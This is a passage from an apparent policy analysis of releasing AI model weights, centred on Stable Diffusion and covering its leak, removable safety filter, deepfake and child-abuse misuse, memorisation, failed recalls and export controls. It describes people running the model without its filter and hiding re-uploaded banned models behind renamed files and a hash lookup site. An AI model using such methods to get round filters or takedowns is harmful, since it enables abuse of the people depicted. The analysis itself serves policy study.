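BLOOM's history was most likely uneventful because the model was not very capable. On the programming problems it barely outperformed GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored 15.4% on the first attempt and had been public since February without restrictions. With 100 attempts per problem, BLOOM solved 55.5% to GPT-NeoX-20B's 41.2%, but OpenAI's Codex, a programming model less than a tenth of BLOOM's size, solved 72.3%. Since BLOOM was never very dangerous, the uneventful history is weak evidence that its licence prevented misuse.

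If BLOOM's release raised the risk of misuse, it probably did so in languages such as Arabic or Vietnamese, which earlier public models of this size had hardly covered. A spammer or propagandist working in those languages gained more from BLOOM than one working in English. BigScience also had the fewest established tests for these languages, so harm there would have been the hardest to notice.

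## Stability AI's Stable Diffusion

In August 2022, a month after BigScience released BLOOM, Stability AI published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion under a licence adapted from BLOOM's. Far more people could run it than could run BLOOM, and some were misusing it within days. Stable Diffusion provides more evidence than the year's other releases about what people do with weights that the developer cannot recall.

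### How the model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program mixes an image *x* with random noise *ε*:

*xₜ* = √*aₜ* · *x* + √(1 − *aₜ*) · *ε*.

The number *aₜ* falls from 1 (a clean image) to 0 (pure noise). The network *f* receives the mixture *xₜ* and the step *t*, and estimates the noise *ε*. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the error ‖*ε* − *f*(*xₜ*, *t*)‖². To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

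To make the picture match a prompt, a second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt's words into numbers, which the diffusion network uses at every step. The first version of Stable Diffusion used the encoder from CLIP, the OpenAI model that EleutherAI's members had used to make pictures in 2021.

Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels, which was slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues noted in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that one leading model took about five days to make 50,000 images on a single data-centre GPU. Much of that computation went into details that people barely notice. The team therefore trained a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called its latent representation, and to restore the picture afterwards. The diffusion model removes noise only from the compressed version.

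A picture of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours has 786,432 numbers. Stable Diffusion's compressed, or latent, version has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. When Rombach and colleagues tested models on filling in missing parts of pictures this size, a model with milder compression than Stable Diffusion's produced 0.34 images a second, and one without compression produced 0.07.

The diffusion network was small, with about 890 million parameters. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the model needed 6.9 GB of graphics memory, which many gaming computers had. It made a picture in a few seconds.

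### Who made it

Björn Ommer's research group invented latent diffusion. The group is at LMU Munich and was formerly at Heidelberg, where it was known as CompVis. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Robin Rombach of the Munich group and Patrick Esser of Runway, a company that makes AI tools for film and video, led the work on Stable Diffusion. Both had worked on the 2021 latent diffusion paper.

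Stability AI, a London start-up founded by the former hedge-fund manager Emad Mostaque, supplied the computers. CSET estimated that training used more than 250 high-end GPUs for about a month and cost about $600,000, far less than a model like OPT-175B.

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, supplied the data. Its LAION-5B collection lists 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions. The developers trained on parts of it, including a subset that LAION had selected with a program that predicts how beautiful people would find a picture. Early testers of Stable Diffusion had provided ratings for that program.

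EleutherAI played a smaller part. Stability AI thanked the EleutherAI community for its support and cited earlier work by Katherine Crowson, an EleutherAI member known as RiversHaveWings, who had since become Stability AI's lead developer of generative models.

The partners later disagreed about credit for Stable Diffusion. Ommer told Forbes that Stability AI "jumped on this wagon only later on" and had used its press department to rewrite history, according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023). Mostaque replied that the company had repeatedly described itself as one of several collaborators.

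Stability AI also changed how it described the release. In August 2022 it announced the public release as its own. *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), its submission to the US government, stated that the Munich group had released version 1.0 and Runway version 1.5, and that the company had taken over exclusive development only in late 2022. The licence names Rombach, Esser and "contributors" as copyright holders. Responsibility was so divided that outsiders could not easily tell who should have tested the model before release, or who could decide to withdraw it.

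### Twelve days from researchers to the public

On 10 August 2022 Stability AI offered the weights to researchers, who downloaded them from Hugging Face after approval. ActuIA, a French AI news site, put the number of researchers at about 1,000. More than 10,000 testers were also using a version on the company's own computers, making 1.7 million images a day.

The weights leaked before the public release. Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022) quotes a TechCrunch article of 24 August, which reported that the model had "leaked early" on the forum 4chan and that users there were making nude images of celebrities. Mostaque called the leak "unfortunate", confirming that it happened. Its date is less certain, since AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives 17 August but lists only the TechCrunch article as evidence.

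If that date is right, the restriction on access lasted a week, the same as for LLaMA in 2023. The leak changed little, because Stability AI was about to publish the weights anyway. But if a researcher had found a serious reason to cancel the public release, it would already have been too late to keep the weights private.

On 22 August anyone could download the model. The public version, 1.4, had received slightly more training than the researchers' version, 1.3.

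Stability AI said it had used data from the hosted test to prepare the release. The company could see what people did with prompts on a supervised service, but not what they would do in private or after fine-tuning the model. Mostaque told testers to wait until the release and make sexual or offensive images on their own GPUs. For abilities that depend on fine-tuning, *q* in the earlier calculation (the chance that waiting reveals a harmful ability) is very low in such a test, however many images people generate.

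### Reasons for the release

Stability AI wanted to let "billions of people" make art and looked forward to an open community exploring the model's limits. It therefore saw discoveries after release as both a benefit and a danger.

Mostaque also objected to a few companies controlling the technology. In an interview with Smith (2023), *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*, he criticised OpenAI for barring everyone in Ukraine from its image generator. OpenAI replied that conditions in certain countries made it difficult to offer its tools there in keeping with its mission. API access lets a developer stop a harasser, but the same control also lets it exclude a whole country.

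Ommer gave ELLIS (2023), a European network of AI researchers, three reasons for the release:

- People could build many other applications on a model that ran on ordinary hardware.
- Synthetic images would soon be hard to distinguish from real ones, and people would understand this better if they could make such images themselves.
- An open training process would let the public discuss where the data came from.

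The first reason requires published weights. A hosted service could have achieved most of the second, and the third depends on publishing the data.

Mostaque used a similar argument about fakes to answer critics. He told a columnist, whose article appeared in the Taipei Times (2022), that faked images were coming anyway and that people would learn to distrust what they saw. This may be true of political fakes, but a sexual image can humiliate the person whose face it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake.

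The company also had commercial reasons. On the day of the public release, it opened DreamStudio, a paid website for making images with the model. New users received 200 free credits and then paid £1 for 100 images, according to PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022). Stability AI planned to keep the model free and charge businesses for an API and customised versions. In October 2022, it raised $101 million from investors including Coatue and Lightspeed, and Fortune (2024) reports that they valued it at $1 billion.

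Stability AI benefited immediately from releasing the model for free, which made the company famous, while other people bore most of the harm. Its public reasons may still have been sincere, but it had a motive to overrate the benefits. The model remained available as the company's fortunes changed. Mostaque resigned under pressure from investors in March 2024, 19 months after the weights became public.

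### Why users could leave out the filter

Stable Diffusion came with a filter that Stability AI called a Safety Classifier. The filter is a separate program that checks each finished picture and blocks it if it seems too close to any subject on a list of unwanted subjects. The image model can make pictures without the filter, which Hugging Face hosts as a separate download.

A company that hosts the model can send users only the output that passes the filter, but people who download the model can run it without the filter. Stability AI announced that users could "readily" adjust the filter's settings.

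The filter still had a purpose, because the model produced inappropriate pictures even for some prompts that looked harmless. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) reports this result from a test with 4,703 prompts that real users had written for image generators. A filter that is on by default protects people who don't want such pictures, but it does little to stop anyone who wants to make them.

A developer can instead remove unwanted images from the training data. Stability AI did this for version 2.0 in November 2022, mainly to make it harder for people to create sexual images of children, as Mostaque told Mercury in *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022). Reversing this requires fine-tuning, which is more work than leaving out a filter.

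Many users were angry about the change. They could no longer make nudes, and the new model was also worse at drawing people in general because the filtering had removed too many ordinary pictures of them. Stability AI relaxed the filtering in version 2.1, about two weeks later. Meanwhile, a group called Unstable Diffusion tried to raise $25 million to train a model on 75 million sexual images, which would exclude images of children.

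Version 2.0 did not stop people from using the first model, as noted in *Stable Diffusion*, a review by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families.

### Representative Eshoo's letter

In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, wrote to the US National Security Advisor and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy about Stable Diffusion. Her letter started the first prominent political dispute over the release of a model's weights.

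Eshoo argued that Stability AI "knew or should have known" that people would misuse the model. In the text published by Vote Smart, she reported that users had posted generated pictures of violently beaten Asian women, and pornography of real people. She quoted Mostaque's message about using one's own GPUs as evidence that the company expected misuse. She thought people had probably already made sexual images of minors, but noted that nobody could know how many because people could use the model in private.

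She asked the officials to use any powers they had, including export controls, against such "unsafe releases", and compared AI models to nuclear materials, which have both peaceful and destructive uses. She also supported wider access to AI and had proposed a publicly funded computing service for researchers.

Eshoo's claim that the misuse was predictable was well founded. Rombach and colleagues had warned in their 2021 paper that cheaper image generators would make it easier to create manipulated pictures, and that deepfakes, or realistic fakes of real people, disproportionately harmed women. Eshoo went too far when she said Stability AI had taken "no discernable steps" against misuse, since she mentioned the licence and the filter, though neither could do much to stop a determined user.

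Export controls were a doubtful remedy because by September people around the world had copies of the model, and Stability AI and the Munich group were outside the United States. Eshoo wanted the government to prevent or control similar releases, which was the only part of the problem it could still affect. She did not ask anyone to recall Stable Diffusion.

Ryan Khurana, chief of staff at the generative-AI company WOMBO.ai, answered her in *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2022). He argued that every general-purpose tool has harmful uses, and that the law should punish people who break it rather than restrict the tool in advance. His examples were Photoshop, which can also produce grotesque pictures, and the internet, for which few people want gatekeepers. He pointed out that Stability AI restricted harmful content on its own API, and that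 developers had built many new products on the model within two months. He added that the same technology could help detect fakes.

Khurana's company made generative-AI products, so he had an interest in the outcome. His proposal works only if the police or the victim can identify the offender and the conduct is illegal. In 2022 few American laws dealt specifically with sexual deepfakes, and Congress did not make publishing them a federal crime until May 2025. Photoshop is also an imperfect comparison because it takes skill and time, whereas a beginner can generate hundreds of pictures in an evening.

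Law (2023), in *The coming AI ‘culture war’*, saw the dispute as part of a wider split among AI researchers. Some wanted to release models through APIs and improve the controls as they learned from users, while others wanted to publish weights with few or no controls so that outsiders could examine and build on them.

Eshoo wrote to the same officials again on 18 October, this time about the risk that AI could help people develop biological weapons. DataGuidance, a legal news service, reports that she cited Stable Diffusion as an example of the harm that models without safeguards could do.

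On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce used the power she had suggested and imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). Four members of Congress worried that this could set a significant precedent and asked for the legal and technical grounds. Unlike the developers of Stable Diffusion, Anthropic had not released the weights, so it could still change who had access.

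### New uses for the same weights

People quickly found new uses for the model. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022), a blog post written a week after the public release, described a user who had turned a crude drawing of a domed city into a detailed painting by giving the model the drawing and a prompt. Others were building a Photoshop plug-in, restyling an animated film clip frame by frame and running the model on Apple laptops.

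A more important addition was personalisation. The first Stable Diffusion could draw a dog, but not a particular user's dog. Three days after the public release, researchers at Google and Boston University published *DreamBooth* (2022), which introduced a way to teach an image generator a new subject from about three to five pictures (*Text-to-Image Synthesis*, 2024). They fine-tuned the model to associate the subject with an unusual word, then used that word in prompts to place the subject in new scenes.

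DreamBooth first demonstrated its method on Imagen, whose weights Google did not release. Outside programmers adapted the method to Stable Diffusion within weeks. They needed both Google's published method and Stability AI's published weights, so neither organisation alone determined what people could do.

In February 2023 Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gave users much finer control over composition. Their program, ControlNet, lets a user specify the outlines of a picture, the distance of objects from the viewer or a person's pose. It has two parts:

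1. The original Stable Diffusion, whose weights stay fixed.
2. A trainable copy of some of its layers, which receives the outline or pose and passes corrections to the original.

The corrections are all zero at the start of training, so the model works as before. The corrections develop gradually as the copy learns from examples. Zhang and colleagues trained such copies on sets of fewer than 50,000 examples and on sets of more than a million. Because the original weights never change, testing them alone could not have measured what the combined system would do.

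Scientists also found uses outside art. *SDXL* (2023), a paper on a later version of Stable Diffusion, cites an experiment in which Takagi and Nishimoto used a latent diffusion model to reconstruct, from recordings of people's brain activity, pictures those people had looked at.

These additions account for much of the release's value. According to Mercury, the photo app Lensa, which ran on Stable Diffusion, was earning more than $1 million a day in late 2022. In its 2024 comments to the US government, Stability AI cited an outside estimate that its image models were behind as much as 80% of all AI-generated images. The company was lobbying for open models and had reason to choose a flattering figure, but the model was undoubtedly very widely used.

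### Recovering training images

Rombach and colleagues had raised another possible problem in 2021. Some generative models can reproduce their training images, and they wrote that no one yet fully understood how far this was true of diffusion models. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) measured this in diffusion models five months after Stable Diffusion's release.

They expected the model to memorise pictures that appeared many times in its training data, so they selected the 350,000 most duplicated examples and used their captions as prompts. For each caption they generated 500 images, or 175 million in all. An original picture normally comes out differently each time, so they looked for captions that had produced at least ten nearly identical results. They then compared these results with the training images, using the distance

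√(Σ(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*)² / *d*),

where *a* and *b* are the two pictures and *d* is the number of values in each. The distance runs from 0 for identical pictures to 1. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

Nasr and colleagues found 94 generated images within a distance of 0.15 of a training picture, and 13 more near-copies when they checked the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye. They give the total as 109, although the two figures add up to 107. They found roughly one near-copy for every 3,300 captions, even though they had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. Most of the copied pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the training data. About 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, and 35% carried an explicit notice that restricted copying.

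The researchers also tested 10,000 unusual training images and recovered none of them. Memorisation was therefore rare, but it did occur, without the consent of the copyright holders or the people in the photographs.

Withholding a model does not stop it from reproducing its training images. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, tried to extract the 1,000 most duplicated images from Imagen and recovered 23. This rate isn't directly comparable with Stable Diffusion's because they tried far more captions on that model, many for images with fewer duplicates. Their test on unusual images is a fairer comparison, and Imagen reproduced 3 of 500.

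Researchers who extracted memorised training pictures from Stable Diffusion needed only to send prompts and collect the results. People can do the same through an API, but its operator can block a memorised picture once someone reports it. Stability AI (2023) said in a submission to the US Senate that it was reducing duplication in its training data.

Researchers were still studying the first models in May 2026, when *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* linked the copying to the numbers that the text encoder produces from a prompt.

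### Sexual deepfakes

Before 2022, most deepfake videos online were pornographic, and almost all of those showed women. Stable Diffusion made still sexual deepfakes much easier to produce, and because people could run it on their own computers, no company could refuse their requests.

The harm later grew through fine-tuned models. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand* summarises a 2025 study of image models shared on Hugging Face and a similar site, Civitai. The researchers found nearly 35,000 models made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. Many of the models showed signs of being intended for sexual images, which the sites' rules forbade.

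These are counts of models, and a downloaded model may have produced no sexual images or thousands of them. Some of the models were based on Flux, a newer open image generator, instead of Stable Diffusion. The counts also leave out anything that people made and shared privately.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

In the autumn of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and has it taken down, investigated a dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. They reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed to make such images and work offline, where nobody could detect them.

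In 2024 the IWF confirmed 245 reports of AI-generated abuse imagery, up from 51 in 2023. In 2025 it found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 in 2024. The first Stable Diffusion made only still pictures, so the increase in videos mainly reflects newer models. The IWF counts what its staff find, so better detection may account for part of any increase.

Such imagery harms real children even when it is AI-generated. Some of it depicts identifiable children, including victims of earlier abuse, and investigators may lose time trying to find children who don't exist.

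In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of this material was also in LAION-5B. David Thiel, its chief technologist, identified 3,226 entries that probably linked to child sexual abuse imagery, about one in every 1.8 million in the collection, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Thiel could not check every link and considered 3,226 an undercount. He thought the images had probably influenced models trained on them, but that they did not necessarily explain most of what those models could produce.

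LAION took the collection offline within days. In August 2024 it published a version that removed 2,236 links matching lists from child-protection organisations. Neither step changed existing copies of the collection or models already trained on it. The Stanford report also recommended that websites stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards.

Thiel could check LAION-5B because LAION had published it. Companies that keep their training data secret may have the same problem without anyone outside knowing, so the discovery partly supports Ommer's case for openness. LAION had warned users that it could not exclude harmful content, but it had not found the illegal images before others trained models on the collection.

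### Predicted misuse and unforeseen abilities

Eshoo complained about harms that the developers had every reason to expect, whereas the irreversibility argument concerns harms not yet discovered. More testing would not have addressed her complaint, because she and the developers already knew that people would make sexual images of celebrities.

When a harm is certain in advance, the developer has nothing to learn about it by waiting, and must choose between publishing the weights and keeping an API. With the symbols of the earlier calculation, publishing is worth 2*b* − *h* over two periods. A permanent API is worth 2*a* − *rh*. Publishing is therefore better only if

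**2(*b* − *a*) > (1 − *r*)*h*.**

The left side is the extra benefit of open weights, and the right side is the harm that would not have happened without them. Mostaque expected an enormous benefit and thought most fakes were coming anyway, which puts *r* close to 1. Eshoo thought the harm was grave and pointed out that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 blocked many of the images people were making with Stable Diffusion, which implies a lower *r*. They disagreed about these quantities, but not about whether anyone could recall the model.

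ControlNet, the brain-imaging experiment and the extent of memorisation fit the irreversibility argument better, since nobody could have measured them in August 2022. ControlNet and the brain-imaging experiment were mostly beneficial, and memorisation was a limited harm.

Personalisation is the most serious case, and it belongs partly to both categories. The original model could imitate celebrities because its training data contained many pictures of them, and early critics mostly worried about famous people. Fine-tuning on a few photographs extended the same abuse to classmates, colleagues and former partners. Stability AI might have foreseen this, because other researchers had published a related method, textual inversion, on 2 August 2022 and demonstrated it on the Munich group's earlier model. The company could still have delayed the public release, which came 20 days later.

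## Attempts to withdraw a released model

The first premise of the irreversibility argument is that a developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. Developers and hosting sites have tried to withdraw several models since 2022. No well-documented attempt eliminated the copies, although some made the models harder to find and use.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022, and the first attempt to withdraw it came almost immediately. In *Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion on the site, julien-c announced on behalf of Hugging Face that Stability AI wanted the model taken down because it considered the release a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach and thanked Stability AI for donating computing power. Stability AI soon dropped the request. One commenter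 joked about downloading the files while reading the argument. Another pointed out that Runway had built version 1.5 from an earlier model, whose licence gave everyone "irrevocable" permission to distribute it and anything derived from it.

The model stayed on Hugging Face for another 22 months. After Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse imagery in its training data, pressure to remove it grew. In August 2024 David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why people could still download it. Runway removed it on 29 August, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. In the same report, David Thiel of Stanford said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery.

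Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer actively maintained. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) says that its writers' questions to the companies involved probably prompted the removal. The timing supports this, but Runway did not confirm it. Hugging Face said only that it had not taken the model down itself.

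By then the file had spread widely. IEEE Spectrum reported that a data scientist at the Integrity Institute had found more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the previous month. Civitai continued to offer the model, saying it did not know what data Runway had used for training and would remove the model only if it saw evidence of misuse.

Within nine days, a community copy was available on Hugging Face. In November 2025, its page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, showed 2.36 million downloads over about a month. Comfy-Org, the group behind a popular program for running image models, posted a second copy. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes its main file as "hash-identical" to Runway's and explains that the group kept it for testing older models and for people who still need it. Other users have since made further copies from these. DeepInfra, a company that runs models for customers,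 still offered the model in September 2025, so people could use it without downloading it.

Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 2 models also later disappeared from Hugging Face. The company has given no publicly known reason, and users who found the pages missing could not tell whether it had deleted the models or made them private. Unofficial copies were already available. The Stable Diffusion 2 models had been harder to misuse than version 1.5 because their training data was filtered.

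### Hashes and download counts

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and the chance that two different files have the same hash by accident is negligible.

If the hash of Comfy-Org's file matches that of Runway's, the two files are identical, and the copy can do everything the original could, including anything people later discover it can do. Runway's page is gone, so checking the match independently requires a reliable record of the original hash.

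Two files can have different hashes and still contain nearly the same model. Comfy-Org offers a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each weight rounded to 16 bits and some descriptive text added to the file. Its hash differs from the original's, but it should produce nearly the same pictures. A hosting site that checks files by their hashes therefore blocks only exact copies.

Download counts are much weaker evidence. A program that fetches the model whenever it starts on a newly rented computer can add thousands of downloads, while a person who saved the file in 2022 and has used it every day since adds none. The count does not show how many pictures people made or what was in them, and it omits copies people obtained elsewhere. Comfy-Org's page gives no figure because Hugging Face does not track downloads of that copy.

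The 2.36 million downloads are about 60% fewer than the 6 million before the removal. The removal may explain some of the fall, but better image generators had also appeared by then, and some users had probably switched to other copies. Even so, the same website was still distributing the model on a large scale 14 months after its publisher withdrew it.

### Faster withdrawals

Runway's model was available to copy for almost two years before the company withdrew it, but Hugging Face acted within days on GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, made GPT-4chan in 2022 by fine-tuning EleutherAI's GPT-J on three and a half years of posts from a particularly toxic 4chan board. Bots running the model wrote more than 30,000 posts on that board in 48 hours, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Kilcher then uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

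Hugging Face at first let people download the model but disabled the box on its page for trying it. In KCramer's discussion thread on the site, *Decision to Post*, the doctor and safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner proposed that people requesting the model should have to describe their research and sign an agreement, as they do for sensitive medical data. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, replied that the experiment on 4chan had been a bad idea but that the model could help researchers study toxic text. He added that the company was already working on a way to restrict access to such models, and it rushed out a first version on 7 June. Fortune (2022) reported that people had already downloaded the model more than 1,000 times.

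Hugging Face soon blocked the model indefinitely because it could not find a licence or gate that would ensure people used it only for research. A user had posted links to copies on the Internet Archive, with hashes for checking them, before Hugging Face announced this decision. Kilcher, posting as ykilcher in *Conditions for availability*, then asked whether the model's page could link to another source. Hugging Face refused and had Kilcher remove the hashes, but it left the discussion and its links public. A company, Cynthia Systems, later announced in the same discussion that it would back up controversial models.

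An employee also wrote there that Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release, and that the company should have asked for a delay. That would have been far more effective than blocking the file afterwards.

Kilcher challenged critics to name a harm that GPT-4chan made possible and GPT-2 or GPT-J did not. This was a reasonable question about marginal risk, because anyone with GPT-J and a collection of 4chan posts could have repeated the fine-tuning. Few people seem to have done so. *GPT4chan Series Release*, which introduced two new models trained on 4chan posts in 2025, states that no serious successor to the original had appeared for a long time. The block and the public criticism may have discouraged others, but people who wanted such a model could also use the surviving copies.

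In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the language model WizardLM 2 and deleted it within hours. They said they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output, according to Android Authority. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub. This is the clearest failed recall of the group, because the developer itself wanted its model back and acted almost immediately. Microsoft wanted to finish testing before people had the weights, though it had not found a particular harm, and a few hours of public access made that impossible.

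Meta's withdrawal of Galactica in November 2022 was more limited. Meta closed the public demonstration after three days because users were appalled by scientific text that sounded plausible but was false, according to VentureBeat. The team said the models were still available to researchers. *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) took this to mean that researchers had to ask for them. But the edit history in Facebook's *galactica-120b* (2022), the model's page under Meta's old name, shows that on 18 November Hugging Face staff only disabled the box for trying the model. The page still offered the largest version in July 2026, and Facebook's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* showed 701 downloads in the previous month.

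Meta never tried to withdraw Galactica's weights, so the case is not an example of a failed recall. Closing only the demonstration was a sensible response to the problem users had found, because casual visitors were the most likely to mistake false text for science, and researchers needed the weights to study why the model produced it.

### Models of real people on Civitai

In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to depict real people, under pressure from its payment processors. Many were small add-on files used with a general image model such as Stable Diffusion. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that the site then deleted at least 50,000 of them.

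Civitai had announced the ban in advance, which gave users time to save the models. They organised on Discord and shared a program for copying models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 of them there, the vast majority depicting female celebrities.

The users gave the files names such as "Test model", so someone searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. They also built a separate website where people could enter a model's old name, address or SHA-256 hash and get a link to the new copy. The reporter found the copies using that website and the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models.

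The 5,000 models are about a tenth of those Civitai deleted. People may have kept the rest privately or uploaded them elsewhere. But anyone looking for a model of a particular person now had to know about the archive, whereas before they could search a popular website. The ban probably stopped some impulsive users but very few determined ones.

### What withdrawal still achieves

Even a failed recall inconveniences users. In July 2025, almost a year after Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a user trying to fine-tune it reached an error page and asked for access in aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*. Someone replied with the address of the community copy. The extra step might deter a curious person but would hardly delay someone determined to misuse the model.

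The removal also broke some programs that automatically fetched settings from Runway's page. People who had not saved the settings could not use these programs until they switched the program to another copy. This affected artists and researchers as much as anyone misusing the model. Users who could not check the hashes of unofficial copies had to trust that strangers had not altered the files.

A developer can also use a withdrawal to warn other websites and users that a model is dangerous or unlawful to keep. Runway gave only a weak warning because it described its withdrawal as routine maintenance. A developer that finds a serious harm would do better to say so, although the publicity may also attract people who want the model because of that harm.

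The earlier calculation can show how effective a withdrawal would need to be. Suppose the developer publishes the weights at once, always discovers a harmful ability by the end of the first period, and then withdraws the model. Let *w* be the share of later use that the withdrawal prevents, and assume that it reduces benefit and harm equally. If nobody else would have caused the harm anyway, waiting with an API is still better when

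***p*(1 − *w*)(*h* − *b*) > *b* − *a*.**

With the invented values used before, this becomes 9.5 × (1 − *w*) > 4, so withdrawal would have to prevent about 58% of later use to make immediate release as good as waiting. Assuming that withdrawal reduces harm and use equally makes it look more effective than it is likely to be. Harm is likely to fall by less than use, because people with a strong reason to misuse a model will look for a copy, while many legitimate users will switch to something newer.

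### What governments can do once copies are out

Governments cannot retrieve copies of a released model, but they can punish what people do with them. In Britain it was already illegal to make, possess or share AI-generated child sexual abuse images, but still legal to possess a model fine-tuned to produce them. The Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reported that offenders were selling such models and that investigators had found a webpage linking to models of 128 named victims of abuse.

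The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, creates an offence to close this gap. In England and Wales, section 72 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply anything "made or adapted" for creating such images, including a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company that unknowingly hosts such a model commits no offence if it promptly removes the model once it knows.

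The offence did not take effect immediately. Some parts of the Act came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police by the law firm DWF. In late August the government's legislation website still listed the section containing the offence, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, as "prospective", meaning not yet in force.

The ban on possession goes further than removing a model from a website, because it gives people a legal reason to delete copies they already have. But the police still have to find those copies, which is difficult when an offender works offline. The offence also targets specialised models, and the Home Office factsheet explains that the offence will not criminalise AI developers. People can therefore probably still possess and share the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, which an offender could use to make a new specialised version.

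Export controls are another possible tool, and they have worked very differently on models that stay on a developer's computers, where the American government has both imposed a withdrawal and reversed it. Its order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observed that the government "effectively withdrew a technology globally" with a single letter. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards.

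Tech Policy Press reported that open-weight models have so far avoided American export licensing because nobody can practically contain their distribution after publication. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) pointed out that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepted that developers lose control when they publish weights, but argued that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, through which many users must pass.

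Most people get their models from a few large websites, so an obvious way to restrict a released model is to target hosting. A law that made websites liable for hosting a dangerous model could make the model much less convenient to obtain and discourage businesses from building on it, but the law would do little to stop people from sharing the model over BitTorrent or on websites in other countries.

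The First Amendment, which restricts laws against speech, may also limit what American governments can do. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any system requiring a licence to publish them include First Amendment protections regardless.

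## Google's decision to withhold LaMDA, PaLM and Imagen

In 2022 Google described LaMDA, PaLM and Imagen in papers but did not release their weights, so it never faced the problem of recalling them. It mostly cited faults it had already found, such as bias. It also withheld public demonstrations and other forms of access that it could have ended at any time.

### LaMDA

LaMDA is a family of models for conversation, the largest with 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues reported in *LaMDA* (January 2022) that they had trained it on 1.56 trillion words, with half of the data coming from conversations on public forums. In transcripts the researchers chose, LaMDA recommended music, wrote short programs with some errors, and answered questions in the role of Mount Everest.

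To measure safety, the researchers wrote rules against slurs, medical advice, instructions for violence and much else, then had people try to provoke the model into breaking them. A response counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of three raters found no violation. The researchers also measured groundedness, the percentage of responses making factual claims that authoritative sources support.

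Google fine-tuned LaMDA to rate its own draft responses, so that the program running it could discard unsafe drafts and pick the best of the rest. Google also trained the model to consult a search tool, a calculator and a translator. In one conversation, LaMDA's first draft stated that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró, who was active decades before her first solo exhibitions. After two searches, the model replaced this claim with a sourced remark about her flower arranging.

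The table gives the results as percentages. Sensibleness is the share of responses that make sense in context.

| Version | Safety | Groundedness | Sensibleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 84.8 | 45.0 | 76.6 |
| 8 billion, before fine-tuning | 87.5 | 47.1 | 79.1 |
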